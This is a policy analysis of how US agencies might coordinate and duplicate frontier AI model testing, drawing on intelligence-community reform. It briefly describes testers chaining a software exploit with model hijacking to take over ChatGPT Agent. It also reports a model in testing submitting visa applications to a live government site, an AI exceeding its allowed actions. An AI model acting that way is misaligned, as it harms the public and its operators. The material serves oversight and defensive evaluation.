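All three problems have counterparts in AI testing. Each additional office that holds an unreleased model without its safeguards is another place from which someone could steal it. Agencies may also shirk, as Ting describes, by leaving the testing to one another. And a minister may approve a risky release because two agencies have looked at the model, even if the second agency used the first one's tools.

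Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective as a group, five are 56% effective and six are useless. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that this collapse comes from assuming a fixed subtraction. If each added guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the group's effectiveness rises substantially before it declines, and never falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data showed which version was right. A later simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error, but its results also depend on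 its author's assumptions.

Bunn suggested testing this by experiment, since nuclear sites already ran mock attacks and could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. Such an experiment would work better with AI testers. The guards always knew when an attack was an exercise, but a coordinator can include a model with a known dangerous ability among the real ones without telling the testers, then check whether a team that thinks it has a backup misses the ability more often. Bunn also warned that hiring guards in a hurry lowers the standard of recruits. The same would be true of a second AI testing team, which has to recruit from the same few specialists as the first.

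### Overlap among intelligence agencies after 2001

Most American arguments about overlap in intelligence have made little use of probability. *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) is an exception, applying redundancy theory to both Congress and the agencies in the reorganisation that followed the 2001 attacks. Besides the two intelligence committees, O'Connell counted fifteen congressional committees that oversaw at least one agency involved in intelligence. Overlapping committees, like overlapping agencies, can catch each other's mistakes, but each committee can also demand a briefing from the same staff.

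Garicano and Posner were more troubled by overlapping records. In a 2010 newspaper article, *What Our Spies Can Learn From Toyota*, they complained that agencies still kept separate terrorist lists and did not share them, more than five years after the 9/11 Commission reported. They counted 16 intelligence agencies officially and more than 20 unofficially, each with political and bureaucratic protectors. Separate lists are a poor form of redundancy because a second list helps only if someone compares it with the first.

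One of the attacks that prompted the article is a good test of the theory. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The agencies already had information about him, and both the CIA and the new counterterrorism centre were responsible for piecing such information together. A White House review in January 2010 said this overlap was intentional and should have provided an extra layer of protection, but it didn't. Perhaps each office relied on the other, as Ting's model would predict, or perhaps both had the same trouble searching their databases, which would be a common-mode error. We can't tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right, and they need different remedies.

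In July 2010 *The Washington Post* published "Top Secret America", a two-year investigation by Dana Priest and William Arkin. They used public records, contracts, job descriptions and interviews to identify 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 companies doing secret work on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence at about 10,000 locations. Analysts were producing some 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored many of them. Work also overlapped, with 51 federal organisations and military commands in 15 cities tracking the money of terrorist networks.

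These figures show that nobody had designed the overlap. An Army general who ran an intelligence school asked the reporters who was responsible for reducing redundancy and keeping everyone from going after the easiest subjects, and apparently no one was. But a count of organisations doesn't show how many of the 51 were following the same money. Some may have been watching different banks, and someone would have to compare their findings to know.

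James Clapper, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, was asked about the series at his Senate confirmation hearing that same week. He answered that "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis", according to The Weekly Standard's *Clapper and the Sprawling Intelligence Bureaucracy* (2010). The argument is that several agencies should analyse the most important subjects, such as Iran's nuclear programme, because competition improves the result. Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell later made a related case for conflict between agencies in general. They argued that adversarial advisers help to prevent groupthink by generating conflicting information, according to the IBM Center for the Business of Government (2018).

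Clapper had a point, but it applies only to analysis. In written testimony, he conceded that the government still needed a single store of terrorism data. Competing analysts can also make the same errors. Thomas Joscelyn of The Weekly Standard agreed with Clapper about competing analysts, but noted that when the joint estimates on Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2007 went wrong, some agencies' independent analyses were wrong too. In the terms used above, $r$ was well above zero. An official who defends an overlap as competitive analysis should be able to name occasions when the competitor reached a different answer and was right.

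The fusion centres had more difficulty passing that test. These are state and local offices for pooling reports of threats, and Zegart (2011) put their number at more than seventy ten years after the attacks. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry into them. Examining what the centres produced is much more informative than counting offices, and the subcommittee's staff reviewed all 610 reports that Homeland Security personnel had drafted from the centres over 13 months in 2009 and 2010.

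The department had cancelled 188 of the drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. Only 94 of the unclassified reports it issued had some connection to terrorism, and more than a quarter of those appeared to duplicate information that an FBI process delivered faster. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. The department could not say exactly what it had spent on the centres since 2003, and its estimates ran from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The department rejected the findings as out of date and misleading.

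Terrorist plots are rare and thirteen months is a short time to look for one, so the lack of a success is weaker evidence than it sounds. The slow copies of FBI information are more damaging evidence, because a report that repeats the same facts from the same source has a correlation near 1 with the original, and its late arrival removes any remaining value.

In April 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at activities instead of reports. It studied five types of field office in eight urban areas, including fusion centres, the FBI's terrorism task forces and centres that support drug investigations. It found 32 instances of overlap in investigative support and 91 in analysis, such as two offices writing intelligence reports on the same subject for the same sort of customer. The GAO accepted that overlap could corroborate information,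 but said it could also burden police with repetitive material. It recommended that the parent agencies hold field offices accountable for coordinating, for example by sharing premises or sitting on each other's boards.

That remedy was fairly mild for 123 overlaps, but perhaps sensible given what the auditors knew. Neither the *Post* nor the GAO measured how often one office caught what another had missed, which would distinguish useful redundancy from wasteful duplication. The Senate staff came closest to measuring this, and they had to read hundreds of reports to do so.

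Merging the offices would not have ended the duplication. The Department of Homeland Security was formed by merging 22 agencies, and its personnel were writing the reports that copied the FBI. Rossi and Freeman (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that consolidating agencies doesn't solve the problems that overlapping duties create. A merger tends to move the same disagreements inside a larger organisation, where they are harder for outsiders to see.

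### Different results on one AI model

AI testing has already produced disagreements of its own. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, tried the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing time, and the two organisations had used different selections of problems.

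A government that receives conflicting results from two testers, without details of how each ran its tests, might conclude that one was incompetent or dishonest. Before treating the gap as an error, a coordinator should check that both teams used the same model version, tools, computing budget and questions. If these match and the results still differ, the disagreement deserves thorough investigation.

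A second 2025 case is closer to what Landau had in mind. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, before releasing it that July. CAISI's testers then found two security flaws that the company had missed. The flaws looked useless at first because other protections blocked them, but the testers got past those protections by combining an ordinary software attack with a trick that hijacks the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

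CAISSI's team succeeded because it combined two skills, conventional hacking and the manipulation of AI models, and this kind of difference lowers $r$. But this is one success that both parties were happy to publicise. Outsiders don't know how many second tests found nothing, and because CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings, they also can't tell how often it disagrees with other agencies.

### What to repeat and what to do once

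Government testers should therefore repeat tests for abilities that are hard to elicit and would have serious consequences if missed, and run a test only once if it is routine or puts a heavy burden on developers.

A second tester helps more on hard tests than on routine ones, up to a point. If each tester misses a share $p$ of dangerous abilities, and their misses have correlation $r$, the second tester catches an additional $(1-r)\,p(1-p)$. For a hard test with $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, that is 8 in every 100. For a routine test, such as a fixed set of questions with known answers, with $p = 0.02$ and the same $r$, it is about 1 in 100. If both teams would miss nearly everything, a second team adds little, and the money should go into better methods.

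A rough cost estimate helps with the other half of the rule. Suppose one model in ten has the dangerous ability and a second test takes two specialists three months. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, each second test costs $175,000. With the hard test above, the second team catches one additional dangerous model in every 125 tests, so each additional catch costs about $22 million. If the teams were independent, it would cost half that. For the routine test, it costs nearly $180 million. Spending $22 million is well worth it to find out that a model can help someone make a pandemic virus, but it is far too much for most consumer harms. These figures leave out computing and the developer's time, and an agency should start by replacing the guesses with its own numbers.

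Applied to the main types of test, the rule gives something like this:

| Test | Second check | Who or what should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking realistic computer networks | Yes, a full rerun | Attack tools and practice network |
| Helping to make biological weapons | Yes | Specialists, who judge the answers without seeing the first verdict |
| Hiding abilities or escaping operators' control | Yes, a full rerun | Method of testing |
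| Getting past safeguards | Yes, but short | People, since each will try different tricks |
| Nuclear weapon design | A second reading inside the Energy Department | Readers |
| Standard question sets | No | |
| Requests for documents, models and engineers' help | No; one request for everyone | |

The second check can sometimes be a review of the first test's record instead of another test. A reviewer can find mistakes in interpretation, which may be enough in biology, where much of the difficulty lies in judging the answers. But finding an ability that the first team failed to draw out takes another team with access to the model. Testing models for nuclear risks is an exception to the general rule, because missing an ability would be very serious but sending the test outside the Energy Department would spread the secrets the test is meant to protect.

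The coordinator can arrange two independent tests with a single request to the developer, because one handover of the model can serve both teams. If the developer will allow only one team to have the model, the coordinator should ask for a second team only when testing for the hazards at the top of the table.

Negative results should get most of the second tests, since replaying the log will usually confirm a positive one. But a second team called in only after negative results will know what the first team found and may not try very hard. The coordinator can therefore mix in some models on which the first team succeeded and withhold the earlier results until the second team has reported. It should also record each team's attempts, hours and computing time. Stephenson notes that an overseer who can't judge technical evidence may still be able to see how much work went into it.

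Every overlap that is kept should have a review date. The reviewer should test both teams on models with known dangerous abilities rather than rely on how many the second team has found in real models, because known cases give a much quicker answer. At one additional catch in 125 tests, a good second team could easily test a hundred real models and find nothing new, and a budget office would cut it. If the first team misses 20 of the known cases, a second team with $r = 0.5$ should find about 8 of those 20, and one that finds none is duplicating the first team's work.

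## Choosing who leads and what powers they hold

A second test can occupy two specialists for three months, and neither their agency nor the developer will be eager to volunteer for it, so someone needs the power to order it. Before deciding who, it helps to ask who controls the money, the staff, access to models, and the final judgement when two testers disagree, because an office can have a senior title and control none of these.

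### Five arrangements

In a taskforce, agencies send people to meetings under a chair but otherwise stay as they are. A lead agency acts for the others on one subject while still doing its own job. A joint centre borrows staff from several agencies and puts them under one director. A coordinator, such as the DNI, sits above the agencies and tries to steer them without running them. A merger puts all the testers into one organisation.

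The table gives the usual division of power, though real arrangements often mix these types.

| Arrangement | Money | Staff | Access to models | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce | Each member | Each member | Members with their own agreements | Each member, for itself |
| Lead agency | The lead, for its own work | The lead, plus anyone the others lend | The lead, for everyone | The lead |
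| Joint centre | The centre's director, though home agencies may pay salaries | The director assigns work; home agencies control careers | The centre | The director, though home agencies may issue their own findings |
| Coordinator | Shapes budgets that the agencies then spend | The agencies, with limited transfers | The agencies, unless the coordinator takes over requests | Often disputed |
| Merger | The head | The head | The head | The head |

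The differences show when testers disagree. Suppose CAISSI finds that a model can't break into a power company's network, the NSA finds that it can, and the developer plans to release it in ten days. A taskforce chair can pass on both findings. A lead agency can pick one, and will be tempted to pick its own. The director of a joint centre can have both teams replay the attack together. A coordinator can request this but may have to wait for two departments to agree. A merged agency may have only one team, in which case nobody would know that a second team would have reached a different finding.

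### What IRTPA gave the director

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) is the best-documented attempt to put a coordinator above agencies that other officials control. In *Intelligence Reform, 2001–2009* (2010), an essay in the CIA's own journal, Patrick Neary traced the post's weakness to the bargain that created it. Neary had worked in the DNI's office.

President George W. Bush moderately supported reform but worried that it might break the intelligence agencies. In the Senate, Susan Collins and Joe Lieberman wanted a strong director with much more control over money. In the House, Duncan Hunter led a fight to protect intelligence support for troops in the field. Neary thought Hunter was in effect arguing for the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, whose department stood to lose some control over its intelligence agencies.

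IRTPA was a compromise. It created a director of national intelligence who was separate from the CIA and whose greatest power was over money. The director determined the main intelligence budget, called the National Intelligence Program, but had less freedom to move money once Congress had approved it. Without the consent of the department head, the director could take less than $150 million a year from a department or agency, and less than 5% of its share of the programme. The director had even less power over staff, and could transfer up to 100 people to a new national centre during its first year. The defence secretary continued to run the NSA and the other military agencies day to day.

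If the same limits applied to AI testing, five per cent of CAISI's $10 million would be $500,000. At the earlier estimate of $175,000 each, that is slightly less than the cost of three second tests.

### Section 1018

Section 1018 of the act also required the president to implement the DNI's powers in a way that "does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of department heads. Fifteen of the 16 intelligence agencies belonged to six departments, so the clause applied to nearly all of them.

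The clause gave agencies a way to stall. An agency that disliked one of the DNI's initiatives could claim that it intruded on its secretary's authority and decline to take part. Lawyers from several agencies and departments would then review the question. The Defense and Justice departments resisted most. According to Neary, initiatives tied to the National Intelligence Program were the exception, which suggests that budget control was the one power the departments could not easily dispute.

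Delay of this kind would be worse in AI testing. If the government has a model for 30 days before release, a two-week legal review uses up nearly half of that time, even if the agency that asked for the review loses.

In July 2008, more than three years after IRTPA, Bush revised Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order on intelligence. In effect, only a cabinet secretary could now claim that the DNI was abrogating a department's powers. This made objecting harder, because an agency's lawyer had to persuade the secretary to take up the matter in person. Whoever drafts the rules for AI testing could easily include a similar provision from the start.

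### Who the CIA worked for

The CIA belongs to no department, so section 1018 did not protect it. Some of its lawyers argued instead that the agency did not work for the DNI, because the DNI did not supervise its daily operations the way a secretary supervises a department.

The act required the CIA director to report to the DNI, and the Senate debate supported that reading. Even so, when Neary gave talks to intelligence officers, CIA employees would come up afterwards and privately correct him for suggesting that they worked for the DNI. In February 2009, more than four years after Congress passed the act, Leon Panetta was asked at his confirmation hearing to run the CIA whether he would report to the DNI. He evaded the question several times before a persistent senator got him to say that "the DNI is my boss".

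Much of the agencies' resistance did not rely on legal arguments. The DNI's staff created a month-long course to give new analysts from every agency a common grounding, and early feedback was good. When the staff tried to make the course compulsory, some agencies tried to have it abolished. The compromise was a two-week optional course, and the CIA stopped sending people to it. On another occasion, an agency sent Neary an official reply but later would not confirm or deny whether its leaders supported that reply.

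The DNI also had trouble finding out what the agencies were doing. A new centre for directing intelligence collection had no live information from any of them, so its staff had to request data manually and rely on the agencies to comply. A coordinator of AI testing would have the same problem if no one had to report which models were being tested that week.

Even the choice of building drove staff away. Congress feared that the new office would become an extension of the CIA, so IRTPA barred it from sharing a site with any agency's headquarters. The staff moved from the CIA's campus in Virginia to an air force base in an isolated part of Washington, and at least a tenth of them soon left, largely because of the commute. Two years later the office moved back to Virginia and lost more. A testing office as small as CAISSI's could lose all of its biologists in a move like this.

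### What integration achieved

Neary concluded that the intelligence community had improved but "remains fundamentally unreformed". He thought the country was safer and credited this overwhelmingly to intelligence spending, which had roughly doubled in eight years. The DNI's office had become a larger and only slightly better version of the small management staff it replaced. That staff had been good at helping agencies work together, but only when the agencies wanted to.

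This is one insider's view, from five years after the office opened. Neary wanted a stronger director and proposed moving the CIA, the NSA and three other large agencies directly under the DNI. After years of being ignored by the agencies, he may also underrate what they did without being told.

In its defence, the DNI's office cited a joint-duty programme that made work outside one's own agency part of the route to senior posts. It had also built a shared library of more than 1.8 million intelligence products from nearly every agency, and an online workspace where analysts could develop ideas together. Neary accepted that these were improvements but thought each was more limited than it looked. For example, the library was still a kind of card catalogue because the agencies kept control over who could read the documents.

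James Clapper became DNI in August 2010, a few months after the essay, and served until January 2017. He made integration his main theme and appointed managers to bring collectors and analysts together on particular countries and subjects. Defenders often cite the search for Osama bin Laden, which ended in May 2011 and combined the CIA's human sources with intercepted communications and satellite pictures. The search is a good example of agencies working together, but it is weaker evidence for the DNI because the CIA led it and every agency already wanted it to succeed. The record is much thinner for harder cases, in which an agency gives up something it would rather keep.

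The office later shrank. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced a plan called ODNI 2.0 that would cut the staff by more than 40% by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. The plan also moved the work of two centres whose subjects matter to AI testing, one on cyber threats and the other on weapons proliferation and biosecurity, to other units. Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, had proposed going further and capping the office at 650 people.

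Neary warned in 2010 that weakening the DNI's office would return the agencies to where they were on 10 September 2001. Gabbard's supporters thought the office had become another layer of bureaucracy. The two complaints are compatible, because an office that can't direct anyone tends to add staff to hold meetings. It is unclear how far the cuts had gone by July 2026, when the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director. Proponents of having the office coordinate AI testing would first need to know how many people it has left and what they know about AI.

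In this record, the early signs of a failing coordinator are that agencies ask for legal reviews of routine requests, make compulsory measures optional, and answer questions late or not at all. The arrangement is already in trouble when staff at an agency can't say whether the coordinator is their boss.

### Joint centres and mergers

Neary also wanted more joint centres, modelled on the military's joint commands. Each would include analysts and collectors from several agencies and have firm measures of success, so that it could close when its job was done. People who share an office and a deadline learn how their colleagues work, which they can't learn from a monthly meeting.

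A joint centre might suit biological testing, where the few suitable specialists are scattered among CAISI, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's laboratories. But the home agencies still decide on promotions, and they may keep their best people and duplicate the centre's work. When Neary wrote, even the counterterrorism centre, the most developed of its kind, did not control the government's analysis of terrorism, because the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency each had their own unit. A joint centre is failing if borrowed testers have to ask their home agencies before signing a finding, or if its posts stay empty while the home agencies are hiring.

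A merger would formally settle who reports to whom. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003 with 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees. That same year, the Government Accountability Office put the department's transformation on its list of high-risk programmes. Ten years later, it narrowed the entry to the department's management but kept it on the list.

One of the merged agencies, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had previously reported to the president. After FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many people blamed its loss of independence, and in 2006 Congress limited the department's power to take away FEMA's functions. Agencies that will accept a merger are also easier to include than those that need one. This merger left out the CIA and the FBI, whose failure to share information had done most to prompt it.

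Merging a few dozen AI testers would be much quicker than merging 22 agencies. Staff could move between hazards more easily, and developers would deal with one organisation. But a merger would probably remove the independent second check, and the nuclear testers would be hard to include because they need to stay close to the Energy Department's secrets. The first warning sign would probably be resignations, since the specialists can earn more elsewhere. Later signs would be that the old teams still work separately under a new name, or that the merged body never reports an internal disagreement.

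### The TRAINS Taskforce and the 2024 memorandum

The United States has tried the lighter arrangements first in AI testing. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI institute chairs. According to NIST, the founding members were the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

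Each member lends its own specialists and equipment. The announcement gave the chair no budget for the group and no power to direct anyone, so the taskforce depends on goodwill. This made it quick to set up, because no department had to give anything away. It has since survived a change of president and a change in its chair's name and mission, and it kept gaining members.

Growth in membership is weak evidence of success, since joining takes an agency almost no effort. The better measure is the number of tests that members have completed together, which NIST has not published. A taskforce usually fails quietly. Members start sending lower-ranking staff, who can't commit anything without checking first, and the group produces plans and papers instead of tests. The taskforce is also not working if the chair learns from the press that a member has tested a model.

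The taskforce came out of a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum divided the work by subject. The AI institute became the government's main contact for developers and led voluntary, unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the risk of models acting on their own. The Energy Department led on nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA was to build a capacity for classified cyber testing. If any agency found a serious danger in a model, the institute would tell the developer.

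In effect, several agencies each led on a different hazard, and one of them handled access for all. This is a sensible design because the body with the expertise makes the judgement and a developer doesn't get five versions of the same request. It is weakest where the agencies' roles meet. The institute had an unclassified cyber role and the NSA a classified one, and the same model could look harmless in one kind of test and dangerous in the other.

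A lead agency may also neglect work outside its own mission. The Director of Central Intelligence had this problem before 2004. Neary notes that a 1949 study had already found that one person could not effectively manage both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. In AI testing, the signs of this problem are that most tests fall within the lead agency's own speciality and that other agencies start approaching developers themselves.

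It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum is still in force. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum was a separate document, but Trump's order also told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. NIST's page on the taskforce, updated in May 2026, still describes the group as carrying out the 2024 memorandum, but that sentence dates from the original announcement. A month later, Trump issued his own memorandum covering some of the same subjects. Agencies should not rely on the 2024 division of roles in a dispute until a White House lawyer confirms that it still applies.

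### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models and deals only with their cyber abilities. It gave officials 60 days to do the following:

1. Three officials design a classified benchmark, which is a standard set of tests, and keep it up to date. They are the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA's director.
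2. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through NIST's director). These officials can advise on the design but don't control it.
3. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director, and may consult others in the defence department.
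4. The three officials also design a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public release may come even later. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

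The order gives the Commerce Department a smaller role than it had under the 2024 memorandum, which made its institute the main point of contact for developers. Despite CAISI's testing record, the department only advises on the design of the benchmark, and the order does not name it among those the NSA's director must consult on the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the NSA's role a "significant institutional choice" because it puts an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI. The NSA also both sets the threshold and applies the benchmark, which raises a separate problem of independence.

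Choosing the NSA to lead work on the benchmark makes some sense. The agency knows how hostile states break into networks, much of that knowledge is secret, and a benchmark built without it could miss the most important attacks. But the order doesn't clearly make the NSA the lead agency for anything else, and it specifies only "the Federal Government" as the body that answers a developer who asks whether a particular model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks and lead agencies puts the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the framework that lets companies disclose their models, so a developer could easily have to deal with two lead agencies for the same model.

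The order requires the NSA to maintain its benchmark whatever developers think of it. In that sense, Breaking Defense (2026) is right that although most of the system is voluntary, "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight". But the order doesn't compel anyone to hand over an unreleased model. If a developer refuses, the NSA may have to wait until it can buy or download the model like everyone else, which is too late for an early warning.

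Ropes & Gray warned that the voluntary steps could come to feel mandatory to companies. By October, Conner was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, even though the order disclaims any licensing power. Such pressure can give the government access to a model quickly, but it also leaves testers dependent on the mood of the White House, and a developer that feels forced may hand over only the minimum.

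The order settles little about the four powers. It provides no new money and depends on what Congress has already appropriated. The agencies keep their own staff, and developers control access. The NSA's director has the final judgement on a threshold, but the order gives no one the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release.

Like section 1018, the order's general provisions state that nothing in it impairs the legal authority of any department, agency or agency head. Most executive orders contain such a clause, so it doesn't reveal much about anyone's intentions. But a department could cite it to stall, and this order has no rule like the one Bush added in 2008 to limit who may object.

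Secrecy could make the problem worse. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but withheld its contents and would not disclose when companies would use it. Even if the framework divides the work clearly, the agencies and developers that have to follow it need to be able to read it. Early signs of trouble with this arrangement would be two agencies asking a developer for the same model, or a developer asking who is in charge and getting two different answers.

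### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about using AI in national security work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

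It also assigns the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the DNI and the NSA's director the shared task of working with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, in consultation with the president's science adviser. The summary names no leader among the four. The work could include joint testing, so it may overlap with the benchmark under the order and with the taskforce's exercises. All three would involve the same developers.

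The memorandum brings in the Energy Department, whose laboratories have no named role in section 3 of the order. But it also makes the same agencies responsible for adopting models quickly and for checking them first. When four senior officials share a task and no one leads it, reviewers should check whether any of them has assigned staff to it. If all four can name someone assigned to the task but no completed work, no one has taken responsibility for it.

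### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration added a coordinator on 4 October 2026, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton in charge. The name follows an order from the previous week for agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press in Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton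 to lead*).

The Force has some advantages that the early DNIs lacked. It answers directly to the president's chief of staff, who can quickly settle disputes between departments. Kupor oversees federal hiring, which matters because a shortage of specialists is the biggest constraint on AI testing. The Force also includes a regulator, Ferguson, whose agency can sue companies for deceiving consumers.

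The Force has no authority of its own. Riley reports that it will recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last area presumably includes loss of control, which fell outside the order. The Force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from its first formal meeting.

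Participants at the meeting discussed no new laws or rules but did divide up some jobs, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. No one is known to have been assigned to coordinate tests.

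An incident that month showed the limits of the Force's position. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models, during testing, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and warned that delay "will not be tolerated" (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The day after the Force's first formal meeting, three agencies published guidance that lists notifying the government as one of ten voluntary practices. Anthropic had reported the incident itself, so neither approach has yet been tested on a company that would prefer not to disclose.

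The guidance also shows that agencies can cooperate without merging. CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (apparently the new name of its AI Security Center) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) together. They agreed to define a control incident as, roughly, an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. With a shared definition, they can at least count the same kinds of incidents. It would be much harder for them to agree on a test result that embarrassed one of them.

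Clayton now has a version of the old double job, leading both the intelligence agencies and the Force, with an office that was supposed to lose two-fifths of its staff. None of the Force's four leaders comes from Commerce, the department that holds the testing agreements. The reported plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House would add people to coordinate tests by taking them away from running tests. If the Force's requests for updates take up testers' time, or if agencies wait for its report before starting work they could do now, the Force will hinder testing more than it helps.

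### Dividing the powers

The American record doesn't favour any one of the five arrangements for all four powers, so it makes sense to split the powers. One lead agency should handle access, because developers have limited patience. CAISI is the obvious choice because it already has the agreements. The body with expertise in each hazard should judge it, as under the 2024 memorandum. Those above that body should be able to order another test but not rewrite a technical finding.

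A coordinator needs only a few enforceable powers. It should be able to see every agency's testing schedule, updated weekly, and to order a second test and pay for it. At $175,000 per test, a $2 million fund would cover 11 tests a year, not counting computing costs. The Director of National Intelligence's experience supports giving the coordinator this money, since departments found it hardest to stall on budget matters.

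A department's head should have to raise any dispute in person within two days, and the test should continue in the meantime. A president could set up most of this by executive order, though Congress would probably have to provide the fund, and the next president could undo the order just as easily. A law would last longer, but getting it passed might require concessions, as it did when IRTPA's supporters accepted section 1018.

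## Sharing test facilities, tools and staff

A fund for second tests would pay for more of them if the second team didn't first have to build its own secure computer room and software. Agencies can share both, along with test questions, specialists and the agreements that give them access to models.

| What agencies share | What sharing saves | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computing | The cost of building and guarding several sites | One breach, fault or queue can stop everyone's tests |
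| Test software | Engineers' time, and trouble reading each other's records | One bug can give every agency the same wrong result |
| Question sets | Experts' time in writing and checking questions | One leak spoils the test for everyone |
| Specialist staff | Hiring for the same rare skill several times | Two verdicts may come from one person, and the home agency may want that person back |
| Access agreements | Lawyers' and developers' time | One agency's lapse may cost all of them the model |

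Adding an agency's name to an access agreement takes almost no effort, but the developer will want to know who can handle its model, and if one agency leaks a result, the developer has a reason to cut off all of them. The agreement should therefore let a developer suspend one agency without suspending the rest. An agency that joins an existing agreement also inherits its gaps. The Congressional Research Service noted, for example, that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

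### One secure facility or three

Suppose three agencies each build a secure facility at a cost of 10 units and run four tests there at 1 unit each. Together they spend $3 \times (10 + 4) = 42$ units. If they instead share one facility that costs 18 units, each test might cost 1.25 units, because staff have to schedule shared use and wipe the machines between users. The agencies would then spend $18 + 12 \times 1.25 = 33$ units in total.

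The saving is 9, or about a fifth. Each further test reduces it by 0.25, so it would disappear at 48 tests even if one facility could handle that many.

If the agencies share one facility, a single breach or breakdown can stop all twelve tests. Suppose each facility has a 10% chance of closing for the whole period, independently of the others. The agencies would lose 1.2 tests on average whether they used one facility or three, but the chance of losing all twelve would be 10% with one and only 0.1% with three.

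For theft, the comparison favours sharing. If each site has a 10% chance of a break-in, a model held at all three has a $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$ chance of being stolen, against 10% for a model held at one. But a shared site is a more attractive target, and the Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could draw attackers. In this example, the chance of a break-in at the shared site would have to rise from 10% to more than 27% before three separate sites were safer.

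Sharing a facility can also create queues. If each test takes a month, twelve tests fill the year, and when two developers offer models in the same month, one has to wait. Because access under Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days, a month's wait could mean no test at all. The agencies should agree on an order of priority before a queue forms. They could also spend part of the saving on a small backup facility. If that cost 5, the total would be 38, still less than 42.

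### Who used the intelligence agencies' shared systems

The intelligence agencies built several shared systems after 2004. The best known was A-Space, an online workspace that opened in 2008, where analysts from any agency could post drafts, ask questions and search several databases at once. Thomas Fingar, the first deputy DNI for analysis, oversaw its creation. Fingar (2024) recalled in *From Mandate to Results* that more than 100 analysts helped develop it and that its utilisation rate passed 90% within weeks, but he did not say what this was a percentage of.

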